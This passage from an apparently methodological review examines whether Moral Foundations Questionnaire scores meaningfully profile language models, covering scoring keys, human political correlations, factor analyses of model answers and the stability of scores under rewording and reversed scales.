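### Two models with the same loyalty score

An example with two invented models, A and B, shows how much can depend on the scoring key. The items and both keys are real. One key is the standard one, and the other follows the seven foundations of Zakharin and Bates, who split loyalty into clan and country and count the item about a soldier's obedience toward country instead of authority.

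| Items | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Love of country; pride in its history | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Betraying one's group; lack of loyalty; standing by family; being a team player | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| A soldier's obedience | 5 | 1 |
| Respect for authority (two items); traditions; disorder | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Different roles for men and women | 3 | 3 |

The two keys turn these answers into very different profiles.

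| Score | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty, standard key (total) | 18 | 18 |
| Authority, standard key (total) | 16 | 16 |
| Loyalty to country (average) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Loyalty to clan (average) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Hierarchy (average) | 2.0 | 3.0 |

(In their discussion, Zakharin and Bates say that one loyalty item moved to country and another to sanctity. The example follows the item list in their results, where both moved to country.)

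Under the standard key, the models have identical scores on both foundations, and both are close to American moderates. Under the newer key, A's answers suggest strong patriotism but little attachment to any smaller group, and B's suggest nearly the reverse. A company choosing a model to help investigate misconduct by its own employees might want to know about B's answers on standing by family and being a team player, but the loyalty totals would not show that the models differ.

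The standard totals are correct sums, but they don't justify the claim that A and B are equally loyal, because that claim treats patriotism and attachment to one's group as interchangeable. The newer scoring key may not suit models, because it was derived from people's answers. A and B differ in their individual answers whichever key is used.

The same thing happens when researchers measure how far a model is from a group of people. If a group averages 3 on each of the six loyalty items, its loyalty total is 18, the same as both models' totals, so its distance from them on that foundation is zero. But each model is 8 points away from the group when their answers are compared item by item. Researchers who only want to know whose answers a model's resemble can use the item-by-item distance, which doesn't require a factor model.

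### One model with two purity scores

An invented Model C answers 1 on all three purity items in the relevance half of the questionnaire and 4 on all three in the judgment half. Its total is 15, somewhat above the moderates' average.

Scaled up to the usual range of 0 to 30, C's purity score would be 6 from the relevance items alone and 24 from the judgment items alone. A study that used only one half of the questionnaire would therefore describe C as either nearly indifferent to purity or strongly concerned about it. This could happen in practice, because Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used only judgment items to profile their four chat models.

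Splitting purity by content does not reveal the problem. Zakharin and Bates divide the six items between purity and sanctity, and each group has as many relevance items as judgment items, so C averages 2.5 on both.

C's answers on the other foundations would help explain the gap. If its judgment answers are also about three points higher on care, fairness, loyalty and authority, the cause is probably the format or a tendency to agree. If the gap appears only for purity, C may endorse statements about purity while describing its own moral thinking in terms of harm and fairness. People can do this too, as Graham and colleagues warned.

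Researchers could rescore the same 30 answers under several published keys, and separately by question format, to see whether their conclusion changes. Contrasts between individualizing and binding concerns will probably hold more often than claims about one binding foundation, because most proposed structures for the original questionnaire separate those two groups. The evidence for the two groups was weaker in the MFQ-2. A conclusion that holds under every key may still be wrong, since all the keys come from research on people.

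### Foundations and politics among people

Data from human respondents substantially support the political interpretation of the scores. The 2009 studies by Graham and colleagues found the predicted differences between liberals and conservatives, and later research has mostly confirmed them. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 89 samples with 33,804 participants and data from another 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org. They found the same basic differences, but these were larger among the YourMorals visitors than in independent samples. The researchers attribute this partly to the visitors' greater interest in politics.

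*Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) pooled another 175 samples, with 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. A positive correlation in the table means that people who are further to the right or more conservative score higher. The last column gives the range that should contain the true correlation for about 95% of comparable samples. It is based on the paper's estimate of how much the true correlation varies between samples, and assumes that this variation is roughly normal.

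| Foundation | Average correlation | Likely range across samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | −.15 | −.41 to .12 |
| Fairness | −.24 | −.51 to .06 |
| Loyalty | .28 | .00 to .52 |
| Authority | .39 | .08 to .63 |
| Purity | .36 | .06 to .61 |

The average correlations match the theory, but the ranges are wide. Authority scores are strongly related to politics in some populations and almost unrelated in others. Fairness and authority were more strongly linked to politics in countries with more individualistic or egalitarian values, and purity was less strongly linked in more traditional ones. The 30-item MFQ also gave stronger correlations than other moral foundations scales for every foundation except care. Castilla-Estévez considers this a possible sign of limited validity, because the choice of scale should not change the relationship much.

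There are also differences within countries. Zakharin and Bates report that the correlations in the 2021 meta-analysis were close to zero in Black samples. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives with little interest in politics did not differ in their moral foundations.

The labels on the political scale also matter. Kivikangas found that liberal-conservative scales were associated more with the binding foundations, and left-right scales more with care and fairness. Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the two pairs of labels outside the United States and suggests that culture may explain the earlier result.

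### Does politics shape the scores?

Moral foundations theory assumes that moral intuitions come before political views and help produce them. If so, earlier foundation scores should predict later political attitudes. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tested this by asking the same people about both at several points in time. Their data came from more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, over 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online.

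Moral foundation scores were poor predictors of later political attitudes. Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals* reports that politics predicted later foundation scores two or three times better than foundation scores predicted later politics. Political attitudes were also more stable over time. Hatemi cautions that prediction does not prove causation, and the researchers claim only "some evidence" in their summary that politics is the better predictor. If foundation scores were less reliable than the measures of politics, that could explain part of the gap, but Hatemi and colleagues report that problems with the questionnaire do not account for their findings.

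In *Moral Leadership in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Kidd and Vitriol (2021) followed 390 supporters of Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump during the campaign, measuring both the voters' own moral foundations and those they attributed to the candidates. Republicans shifted their own scores toward those they attributed to Trump, and also changed their view of Trump to match their own scores. Democrats changed only their view of Clinton. Voters' July and October scores correlated at only .56 for the binding foundations and .46 for the individualizing foundations.

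It is still unclear whether party loyalty helps produce the scores. *Which Comes First*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, revisits the question using a panel from the 2024 election. If party loyalty does help produce the scores, a person's conservative profile is partly a result of being a conservative.

### Why the label does not carry over to a model

A score that is a sign of a particular trait in people may not be a sign of it in a language model, because the model's scores have different causes. People's answers can reflect a religious upbringing or involvement in party politics, whereas a model learned from text that includes the moral language of every political camp and was then trained by its developers to respond in certain ways. An evenly weighted profile could come from the conservative opinions in that text or from a tendency to give similar answers to every question.

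Even for people, a high authority score is an uncertain sign of conservatism. At a correlation of .39, someone whose authority score is one standard deviation above average is politically to the right of the average person about two times in three, if both measures are normally distributed. That estimate depends on a correlation measured in people, and the profiling studies do not provide a corresponding figure for models. Yuan and colleagues came closest, but they measured how models' political answers shift under instruction, not whether models with higher authority scores are usually more conservative.

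To produce such a figure, researchers would need to measure models' politics without similar agree-or-disagree questions, for example by recording which policies each model favors when it gives advice. They would then have to check, across many models, whether foundation scores correlate with that measure.

Researchers would also have to rule out other explanations for a correlation, because models differ from each other in ways that people don't. Kearns argues that the main factor found across models in ability tests often just reflects their size. Kirgis found that larger models were usually further from the human average on moral scores, so these scores could have the same problem.

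Calling a model "conservative" also requires naming a country and a population, because the same profile may be closest to conservatives in one sample and to moderates in another. For a model used worldwide, no sample is the obvious comparison. A reader can check the statement "Its five scores were closest to the average of conservatives in this American sample." Shortening it to "the model is conservative" adds claims about the cause of the scores and about the model's other opinions, which the comparison did not test.

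### What the scores can do without a settled structure

A score can be useful without measuring a hidden trait. A consumer price index usefully combines the prices of bread, fuel and rent whether or not those prices have a common cause. A purity score can likewise summarize six answers.

The score can be defended as a summary of the answers, but that defense doesn't justify treating the score as the reason for the answers or expecting a similar score on six other questions about purity. The summary also depends on the choice of items and their weights. A price index can base its weights on what households spend, but the MFQ's equal weights have no comparable justification if the items don't measure one thing. Readers therefore need to see the individual answers as well.

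Another defense is that the scores predict other things, and for people the evidence is fairly good. *Murky Morality* (Bidwell, 2020) analyzed MFQ answers from 1,261 Facebook users. The factor models did not reach the standards of fit set in advance, but the foundations were still related to political identity in the predicted directions. Kidd and Vitriol cite studies in which foundation scores predicted how Americans voted in 2012 and 2016. The revised questionnaire also predicted related psychological measures better than the original, even though, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), its foundation scores correlated strongly with those from the original.

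Psychologists can therefore use the scores for prediction before they agree on the factors. But they then can't explain why the prediction works, so they lack a reason to expect it to work elsewhere. In the meta-analysis of studies outside the United States, the correlations already vary widely between human populations. To predict a model's behavior from its scores, researchers need to show that the scores predict behavior in models, not just answers to another questionnaire.

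Researchers can also use the scores to compare models with each other. If two models answer the same items under the same conditions and one totals 24 on loyalty while the other totals 12, they respond differently, and researchers don't need a human sample to establish that. A developer could use this comparison to check whether an update changed a model's answers to moral questions.

Anyone who makes this defense has to give up the comparison with people, and therefore the political label. The defense also doesn't quite support saying that one model values loyalty more than another, because that would require the items to work the same way in both models. An update that makes a model more likely to choose extreme numbers can change its totals without changing its moral views. A model's answers can also change while its totals stay the same. If an update turned Model A into Model B, 11 of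 the 12 answers behind its loyalty and authority scores would change, but both scores would stay the same.

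## Do language models' answers form the same factors?

Factors describe differences between respondents, so testing whether models' answers form the five foundations requires first deciding who the respondents are. They could be different models, one model answering as many different people, or one model filling in the same questionnaire many times. Factor analysis can be run on any of these sets of answers, but the resulting factors mean different things.

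### What counts as a sample of models?

This example uses two judgment items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), one about children learning respect for authority and one about compassion as the most crucial virtue. The correlations are invented.

Suppose some models agree more readily than others with any statement. Across 50 models, answers to the two items might then correlate at .5. If one of those models instead answers as 50 different people, and portrays conservatives as strongly endorsing authority but only weakly endorsing compassion, and liberals as the reverse, the correlation might be −.4. If the same model answers 50 times without a persona, starting a new conversation for every item, its answers vary a little because models choose their words partly at random. The random draw for one item is independent of the draw for the other, so the correlation differs from zero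 only by chance, whatever the model values.

| Respondents | Correlation in the example | What a factor would describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 models | .5 | A way in which models differ from each other |
| 50 personas, one model | −.4 | Which answers the model has learned to expect from the same person |
| 50 runs of one model, with a new conversation for each item | 0 | Nothing, since the answers can't vary together |

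Repeated runs can produce factors if the model sees its own earlier answers, because it may then try to be consistent with them.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population from which each prompt draws a member. Researchers have treated models both ways. The choice matters because nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual, as Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*.

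Factor analysis can't detect a concern that all respondents share equally. If every model rated cruelty extremely relevant, the item's scores would not vary, so it would drop out of the analysis.

Profiling studies compare models with each other and with people, so a sample of different models comes closest to what they need.

### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) used such a sample in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models from 16 companies 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, mental health, attitudes and values. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to 2026 releases such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

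Each model received every item in a separate message and normally answered it once under each of three prompts. The neutral prompt told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire and had to reply with a single whole number. The second prompt instructed it to answer as a typical human, and the third to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning came closest to the human experience in the question.

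For each questionnaire, the researchers gave each model one score by adding up its item answers, weighted by the items' loadings on the questionnaire's first dimension. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the scores, explained 47.1% of that variation under the neutral prompt, and the second explained 12.0%. If the scores had been unrelated, the first component would have explained only about 8% in a sample of this size.

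So one dimension accounts for nearly half of the differences between models on questionnaires about subjects as varied as anxiety, religion and conspiracy theories. (The 47.1% refers to the questionnaire scores, not the individual answers, which vary in many other ways.)

Plisiecki and colleagues connect this dimension with how readily a model claims to have experiences. The item about emotions feeling overwhelming when upset correlated with the dimension at .817. They also had three psychology students rate 300 items without seeing the models' answers, and could match 289 of these items to the dimension. With the other ratings held constant, items about inner life tended to correlate more positively with it (a standardized coefficient of .233), and items that make a person look good more negatively (−.406). Models with high scores therefore tend to report feelings and personal failings,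 which models with low scores tend to deny.

Asking the models for a typical human's answers reduced the typical variance between them by about 61%, with much larger reductions on some items than others. A score that gave most weight to the items with the largest reductions correlated at .864 with the component. This further suggests that much of the disagreement between models may come from whether they answer as if they had a human life. But the score and the component both use the same neutral answers, so they are not independent.

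The researchers acknowledge that the interpretation is incomplete. Together, the six properties the students rated explained 22.1% of the variation in how items correlated with the component.

Some of the remaining variation may come from the direction of the answer scales. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, including items about being hurt by criticism and worrying about poor performance. In its standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, a model that claimed to be hurt by criticism gave a low number, and these items fit the interpretation after all.

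A few MFQ items assume that the respondent has a human life, though most don't ask about feelings or bodily sensations. A model that refuses to answer as a person may give low ratings to both the item about pride in one's country's history and the item about obeying orders as a soldier. The two ratings would then correlate across models for a reason unrelated to loyalty or authority.

### Two factors from 34 models

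The appendix reports a separate factor analysis of the MFQ, one of the 45 questionnaires. The analysis included only the 34 of 50 models that gave a usable answer to every item under the neutral prompt. It covered 32 items and retained two factors, not five.

The analysis almost certainly included the two unscored attention checks in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, because the questionnaire has 32 questions only when both are counted. The researchers removed any item that all the models answered identically, but they report doing so only for two other questionnaires. If the checks were included, the 34 models disagreed at least slightly on the one about whether being good at maths is morally relevant.

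The appendix does not give the loadings, which are needed to interpret the two factors. They could be individualizing and binding concerns, the relevance and judgment formats, or a tendency to agree plus something else. Exploratory analyses of people's answers also tend to find two factors, so finding two does not distinguish models from people.

The sample is also much too small to establish a structure. With 34 respondents, when the true correlation between two items is zero, the observed one will fall between about −.34 and .34 in 95% of samples, and a factor analysis of 32 items relies on 496 correlations. Single answers are noisy too. Three items appeared twice in the full set of questionnaires with identical prompts, and the models' two answers correlated at only .55.

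Noise on this scale can hide real factors. Plisiecki and colleagues chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, the same comparison with random numbers that Harper and Rhodes ran. With 34 respondents and 32 items, the first dimension in random numbers covers about 11% of the variance on average. In a very large sample, a real foundation that was unrelated to the others and whose six items each loaded .5 would cover only about 7%. Sampling error would inflate that figure too, but parallel analysis could still easily miss such a foundation.

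The method retained an implausible 30 dimensions for the HEXACO, a 100-item personality test designed to measure six traits. Thirty was the maximum possible because 31 models had answered every item. Plisiecki and colleagues warn that results for a single questionnaire can be unstable when few models answered all of it.

The MFQ result is therefore weak evidence against five factors in models, and no evidence for them.

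### Factors from a nonsense word

Another of the 45 questionnaires, the Gavagai scale, has eight items about a made-up word. It comes from a 2020 paper on survey data by Arias and colleagues, *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*. The models' answers to this scale also produced two factors.

| | MFQ | Gavagai scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with complete answers | 34 | 45 |
| Items | 32 | 8 |
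| Factors retained | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared loading on the first factor | .235 | .279 |
| First factor's share of all squared loadings | 70.9% | 60.3% |

"Gavagai" is a nonsense word, so models can't differ in how much of it they have, and something else must make their answers vary together. Some models may agree with items or choose the middle of the scale more often than others, or respond differently to positive and negative wording. Models may also answer as if the word had a particular meaning. Whatever the cause, the nonsense items had a slightly higher average squared loading on their first factor than the MFQ items had on theirs.

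This means that finding factors in models' answers is not enough to show that moral concerns produced them, though it doesn't prove that the MFQ's two factors are also answering habits. Researchers could check whether they are by comparing the models' scores on the two questionnaires. If the models with high Gavagai scores were also the ones with high scores on an MFQ factor, that factor would probably have little to do with morality.

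### Personality tests on models

More researchers have tested the factor structure of personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory–2, which has 60 items on five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered it as 100 fictional people, whom the prompts described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike."

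None of the language models reproduced the pattern found in people, whose answers to this questionnaire separate fairly cleanly into five groups. The next table shows how well the five-factor model fit when the language models could see their earlier answers. The alphas are averages over the five traits, and the fit values for people come from a similar 50-item questionnaire.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI | RMSEA |
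| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | .94 | .32 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .36 | .10 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .58 | .12 |
| People | .87 | .71 | .07 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit. Its answers correlated strongly with each other, but not in the pattern expected from five traits. Alpha alone would have made Llama 2 look like the best respondent.

The factor model does not fit people's answers well either, so GPT-4's CFI of .58 is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems. But the gap between people and GPT-4 widened when Sühr and colleagues analyzed each trait separately and divided it into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's developers had done. The average CFI was then .90 for people and .55 for GPT-4.

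They also measured how far models agree with statements regardless of content. On the 50-item questionnaire, they reversed the scores for items such as "I am introverted" so that a high number always meant more of the trait. Their measure of agreement bias is

agreement bias = average of the ordinary items − average of the reversed items

A respondent who answers consistently gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 − 1 = 4. The bias was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, far higher than usual among a million people who had taken the test online. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of those people.

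Without reversed items, the MFQ could not expose this habit in a model.

Peereboom and colleagues used repeated runs instead of personas. They collected about 400 responses from each of three GPT models, varying the temperature at random, and compared them with the responses of 365 people in Britain. The questionnaires were a 60-item version of the HEXACO and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

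The six-factor model of the HEXACO had a CFI of .75 when fitted to people's answers. When fitted to GPT-3.5's answers, it produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and for GPT-4 it did not converge. On the dark-trait scale, the correlations between items were too weak in both language models' answers for any factor analysis. A third language model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers had to exclude it.

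They conclude that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in models and that the traits may not exist in models at all. Their results support the warning about the questionnaires better than the claim about whether the traits exist. If GPT-4 Turbo had a perfectly stable personality, it would give the same answers every time, and this method would find no factors in them. Repeated runs show whether one model's answers to different questions rise and fall together, and they may not do so even if the model has firm and distinctive traits.

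Results for personas have a different weakness, because they depend on how the personas differ. Saying that a persona likes hiking, for example, gives a model little reason to make that persona more or less conscientious. But models have also failed to reproduce the expected factors with other questionnaires and prompts. In *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024), OpenAI models did not reproduce the five personality factors under either of two styles of persona prompt. Münker's *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* found that none of six models reproduced the four dimensions of a humor styles questionnaire.

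### When the expected structure does appear

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave two GPT and two Llama models 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, covering how useful and easy to use they are and whether the respondent will buy from Amazon again. GPT-4o's loadings ranged from .86 to .94, compared with .78 to .93 for 248 people. Only the oldest Llama model had a loading below .50.

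The models had barely varied their answers, even at different temperatures, so the researchers created variation. In each of 500 runs per model, they picked a question at random and filled in a random answer. They then asked the remaining questions in random order, showing the model all the answers so far and taking its most probable reply each time.

This procedure helps produce high loadings. If the random answer rates how easy the recommendations are to understand as a 2, a model that answers consistently will also give a low number for how easy they are to learn to use. In the next run the random answer might be a 6, and the related answers will go up. Across 500 runs, the random starting numbers make the answers to similar statements rise and fall together. The loadings show that the model can identify related statements, but they don't show that it has an attitude toward Amazon.

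Sühr and colleagues also tried setting the first answer by hand, without personas, but this did not produce the five personality factors. The Amazon survey was an easier test, with only 13 statements, none of them reversed and several that nearly repeat each other. Li and colleagues also used a method that assigns each item to its factor in advance, and they did not report a CFI or RMSEA.

Even in Li and colleagues' study, the factors were related differently in the models than in people. In people, ease of use predicted intention to buy much better than usefulness did (coefficients of .65 and .22), but in all four models usefulness was the better predictor. Li and colleagues count this as agreement with people because every coefficient was positive and significant.

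Models can also preserve some structure when they imitate real individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer 68 questions as those people. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, they compared the models' loadings with those of real employees. The similarity was greater than one would expect after shuffling the items for 27 of the models, but not for the other 10.

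The models also got the direction of many relationships right. But on an overall measure of similarity to the human data, the best model scored .81, compared with .82 for a purely statistical method fitted to other employees' answers and .89 for the real answers of the people being imitated. The models' answers were more coherent than the human answers and used less of the scale.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* reports a more favorable result. Models received the Big Five answers of 816 people and role-played how those people would answer nine other questionnaires. The correlations between questionnaires in the models' answers closely followed the human pattern (R² above .88).

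This conflicts with the failures less than it seems to. Sühr and colleagues examined correlations between single items and gave their models only short descriptions, whereas these models were given a person's own answers and the comparison was between whole questionnaires. A model can reproduce the tendency of anxious people to have lower self-esteem without reproducing how 60 separate statements vary together. Both results concern how models represent people, so a successful imitation of people's moral foundations would not show that the model's own answers have that structure.

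### Is the problem the questionnaire or the method?

A factor analysis could fail because of the test format. A model might have consistent moral tendencies that show up when it gives advice or compares two actions, yet answer numbered scales mainly by habit. The strong effects of prompts in Plisiecki and colleagues' study make this plausible, as do the large gains in fit from adding method factors to analyses of people's MFQ answers.

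But if format is the only problem, a factor model that accounts for it should fit better. Sühr and colleagues tried adding a factor for the tendency to agree. With people's answers, this brought the fit close to the usual standards, but with the language models' answers, the analysis never converged. This may be an estimation problem, since each analysis had only 100 respondents.

The MFQ would allow a better test, because it covers every foundation in two formats, relevance and judgment. If models' relevance and judgment answers about purity correlated more strongly than their judgment answers about purity and care, content as well as format would be shaping the answers. That comparison would need many more models than 34. Even a stronger correlation would not establish what the factor is. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that good statistics cannot show what, if anything,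 a score refers to inside a model.

Factor analysis may also be the wrong method for models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes conventional factor analysis as inappropriate for its data because variations in a prompt are not like random differences between individuals. It still reports an exploratory check on 13 models whose data were suitable, with stronger signs of the Big Five personality traits in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

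Samples of different models have a similar problem, because models from one company share training data and methods. The 50 models in Plisiecki and colleagues' study come from 16 companies. Seven are from OpenAI, six from Google and six from Anthropic, and three are closely related versions of Llama 3. If half the variation in each answer were between companies, the 50 models would give correlation estimates only about as precise as those from 27 unrelated models. A factor could also just reflect how one company's models differ from another's.

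This objection doesn't help defenders of moral profiles much. If factor analysis doesn't apply to models, researchers can dismiss its failures there, but they also can't cite its successes in people as evidence that models have the five foundations. They would need some other reason to think that a model's six purity answers measure the same thing and can be added up.

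## Are a model's scores stable, and do they predict what it does?

Adding up a model's answers could be justified if the totals predicted what the model does in ordinary use and stayed about the same when a researcher changed something irrelevant. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions on 17 models. It treated each model as one individual and ran no factor analysis.

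They used the MFQ and two questionnaires about prejudice. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements, half about hostile sexism (women as rivals who manipulate men) and half about benevolent sexism (women as pure and in need of men's protection). The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions, such as whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder. The models included several sizes each of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments.

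### Small changes to the questions

Each model answered every item separately, in five runs. Jung and colleagues then changed the prompts in three ways. They reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. The table gives the share of MFQ answers that stayed exactly the same.

| Change | Average of 17 models | Lowest | Highest |
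| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded items | .63 | .41 (Gemma 3 12B) | .85 (Centaur) |
| Reversed list of options | .58 | .40 (Llama 3.1 8B) | .72 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Different punctuation | .88 | .61 (Gemma 3 1B) | .97 (three models) |

Rewording can change what an item means. For example, the claim that justice is the most important requirement for a society became the claim that justice is essential for a good society, which is easier to accept. So Jung and colleagues also gave the original and reworded items to 144 Americans. On the MFQ, every model's consistency was within the human range. But that range excluded only extreme outliers, so a model could be much less consistent than the average person and still fall within it.

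The reversed list is stronger evidence that the scores are unstable, because reversing the answer options doesn't change the question's meaning and earlier research suggests that it hardly changes people's answers. With the options reversed, the models changed their MFQ answers about four times in ten. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed but changed every one when the list was reversed, as if it had picked options by position.

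Some of these changes in answers are probably random, because the models ran at their default temperatures and could give different answers to the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to 67% of MFQ items after the punctuation change and 62% after either of the other changes, so most of its inconsistency may not come from wording or order. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the same answer to 97% of items after the punctuation change, but only 56% and 47% after the other two, which suggests that wording and order did affect its answers.

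The measure also counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 0 to 5. If most of the changed answers moved by one point, and in different directions, a foundation score could stay nearly the same even though half the answers behind it changed.

### When a flat answer looks human

When Jung and colleagues reversed the list of answers, they kept each number with its label, so a program that always printed 3 would have passed their test perfectly. Andersen and Dichas reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement or relevance, and then converted the answers back to the ordinary scale.

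The researchers gave the Norwegian MFQ to six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models were Gemma 4, three versions of Qwen and two versions of NorMistral, a family specialized in Norwegian. The largest had 14 billion parameters. The researchers took the probabilities each model assigned to the numbers 1 to 6 and used the weighted average as its answer, instead of collecting replies.

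To pass the questionnaire's attention check, a model had to answer both unscored items on the expected half of the scale. Among the Norwegian respondents, 92.2% passed, so the researchers required each model to have at least a 92.2% probability of passing. Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B met this standard, but the other three did not.

The three models that failed still had foundation scores close to the Norwegian averages. The smallest Qwen model chose the same number for most items, and the NorMistral models tended to write prose instead of a number. Their probabilities were spread out or concentrated near the middle of the scale, where people's averages also fall.

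For the models that passed, Andersen and Dichas measured how close each profile was to the Norwegian average with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds the model's five foundation scores and μ holds the human averages. Σ contains the variances and covariances of people's scores. Multiplying by its inverse makes a gap count for less on a foundation where people differ a lot, and also for less if it follows a pattern that is common among people.

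With only two foundations, the formula becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the model's gaps in human standard deviations and r is the correlation between the two foundations. Care and fairness correlate at .61 in the Norwegian data. A model that is one standard deviation above average on both has a squared distance of 1.24. If it is one above on care and one below on fairness, the squared distance is 5.13, because few people combine high care with low fairness.

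The average squared distance of the Norwegians from their own mean is 5, the number of foundations. The next table compares that with the values for the models and for two imaginary programs that ignore the questions. The values for the programs follow from the published Norwegian averages, standard deviations and correlations.

| Respondent | Ordinary scale | Reversed scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
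| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | failed the attention check |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 |
| Gemma 4 | 5.42 | 2.80 |
| Average Norwegian | 5 | |
| Program that gives all six numbers equal probability | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Program that always prints 4 | 2.0 | 7.6 |

Reversing the scale cut Gemma 4's squared distance from the average almost in half. If people's scores are roughly normally distributed, about 63% of Norwegians are closer to the average than Gemma 4 was on the ordinary scale, and about 27% are closer than it was on the reversed scale. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which result was closer to the model's real profile, so they averaged the two sets of scores, which gave a squared distance of 3.65.

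The attention check matters because the program that always prints 4 comes closer to the Norwegian average than any of the models did on either scale. A small distance is therefore no evidence that a model's answers depend on what the items are about. Reversing the scale detects this program, but not the one that gives every number the same probability.

A stable result isn't enough either. The smallest Qwen model had failed the attention check, yet its scores put the five foundations in exactly the same order for three of the four prompt endings the researchers tried.

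Whether a model passes can also depend on the persona in its prompt. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing on the ordinary scale and about 30% on the reversed one. When the prompt described an adult Norwegian with a moderate moral outlook, the model's chance of passing on the reversed scale rose to about 98%. The same description lowered Gemma 4's squared distance from 3.65 to 2.05 and Qwen3-14B's from 6.26 to 2.37. Some of that improvement may reflect milder answers, since the program that always prints 4 does equally well.

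A model could match the human averages perfectly without reproducing the human correlations. Andersen and Dichas asked each item in a new conversation, so one answer could not depend on another. When they simulated answers by drawing separately from each item's probabilities, the covariances between items fell to about zero. They also presented the items together, but only Gemma 4 gave usable answers on both scales, to 27 of the 32 items on the ordinary scale and 19 on the reversed one.

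### The same model as 100 people

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separate variation between personas from variation between repeated answers. They asked 15 models to answer the MFQ as 100 different personas, repeating every question ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

For each persona and question, the researchers computed the standard deviation of the repeated answers. "Moral robustness" (R) is 1 divided by the average of these standard deviations. "Moral susceptibility" (S) measures how much answers differ between personas. To compute it, they averaged each persona's repeated answers to each question, took the standard deviation of those averages across the personas, and then averaged the results over the 30 questions.

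| Model | Robustness | Typical spread of repeated answers (1/R) | Susceptibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 points | 0.75 points |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 points | 0.66 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 points | 1.04 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 points | 0.92 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 points | 0.70 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 33 times as robust as DeepSeek V3, but robustness is the reciprocal of how much a model's repeated answers vary, so the ratio makes small differences in variation look large. Even DeepSeek's answers typically varied by only about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. For every model, changing the persona affected the answers more than repeating the question did. The models' average purity score was 1.95 with no persona, 4.40 with one persona and 1.02 with another.

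High robustness means only that a model repeats its answer when given the same prompt at a low temperature. Costa and colleagues did not reword the items or reverse the options, so a model that always chose the last option would have had perfect robustness.

A model's company or family explained 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). It also explained 54% of the variation in susceptibility, but this was not statistically significant. With only 15 models, that is weak evidence that family doesn't matter for susceptibility. The researchers take this difference as a sign that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the later stage when developers shape a model's behavior, and susceptibility from the earlier training on large amounts of text. But companies differ in both stages, so the evidence doesn't separate their effects.

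### Advice on moral dilemmas

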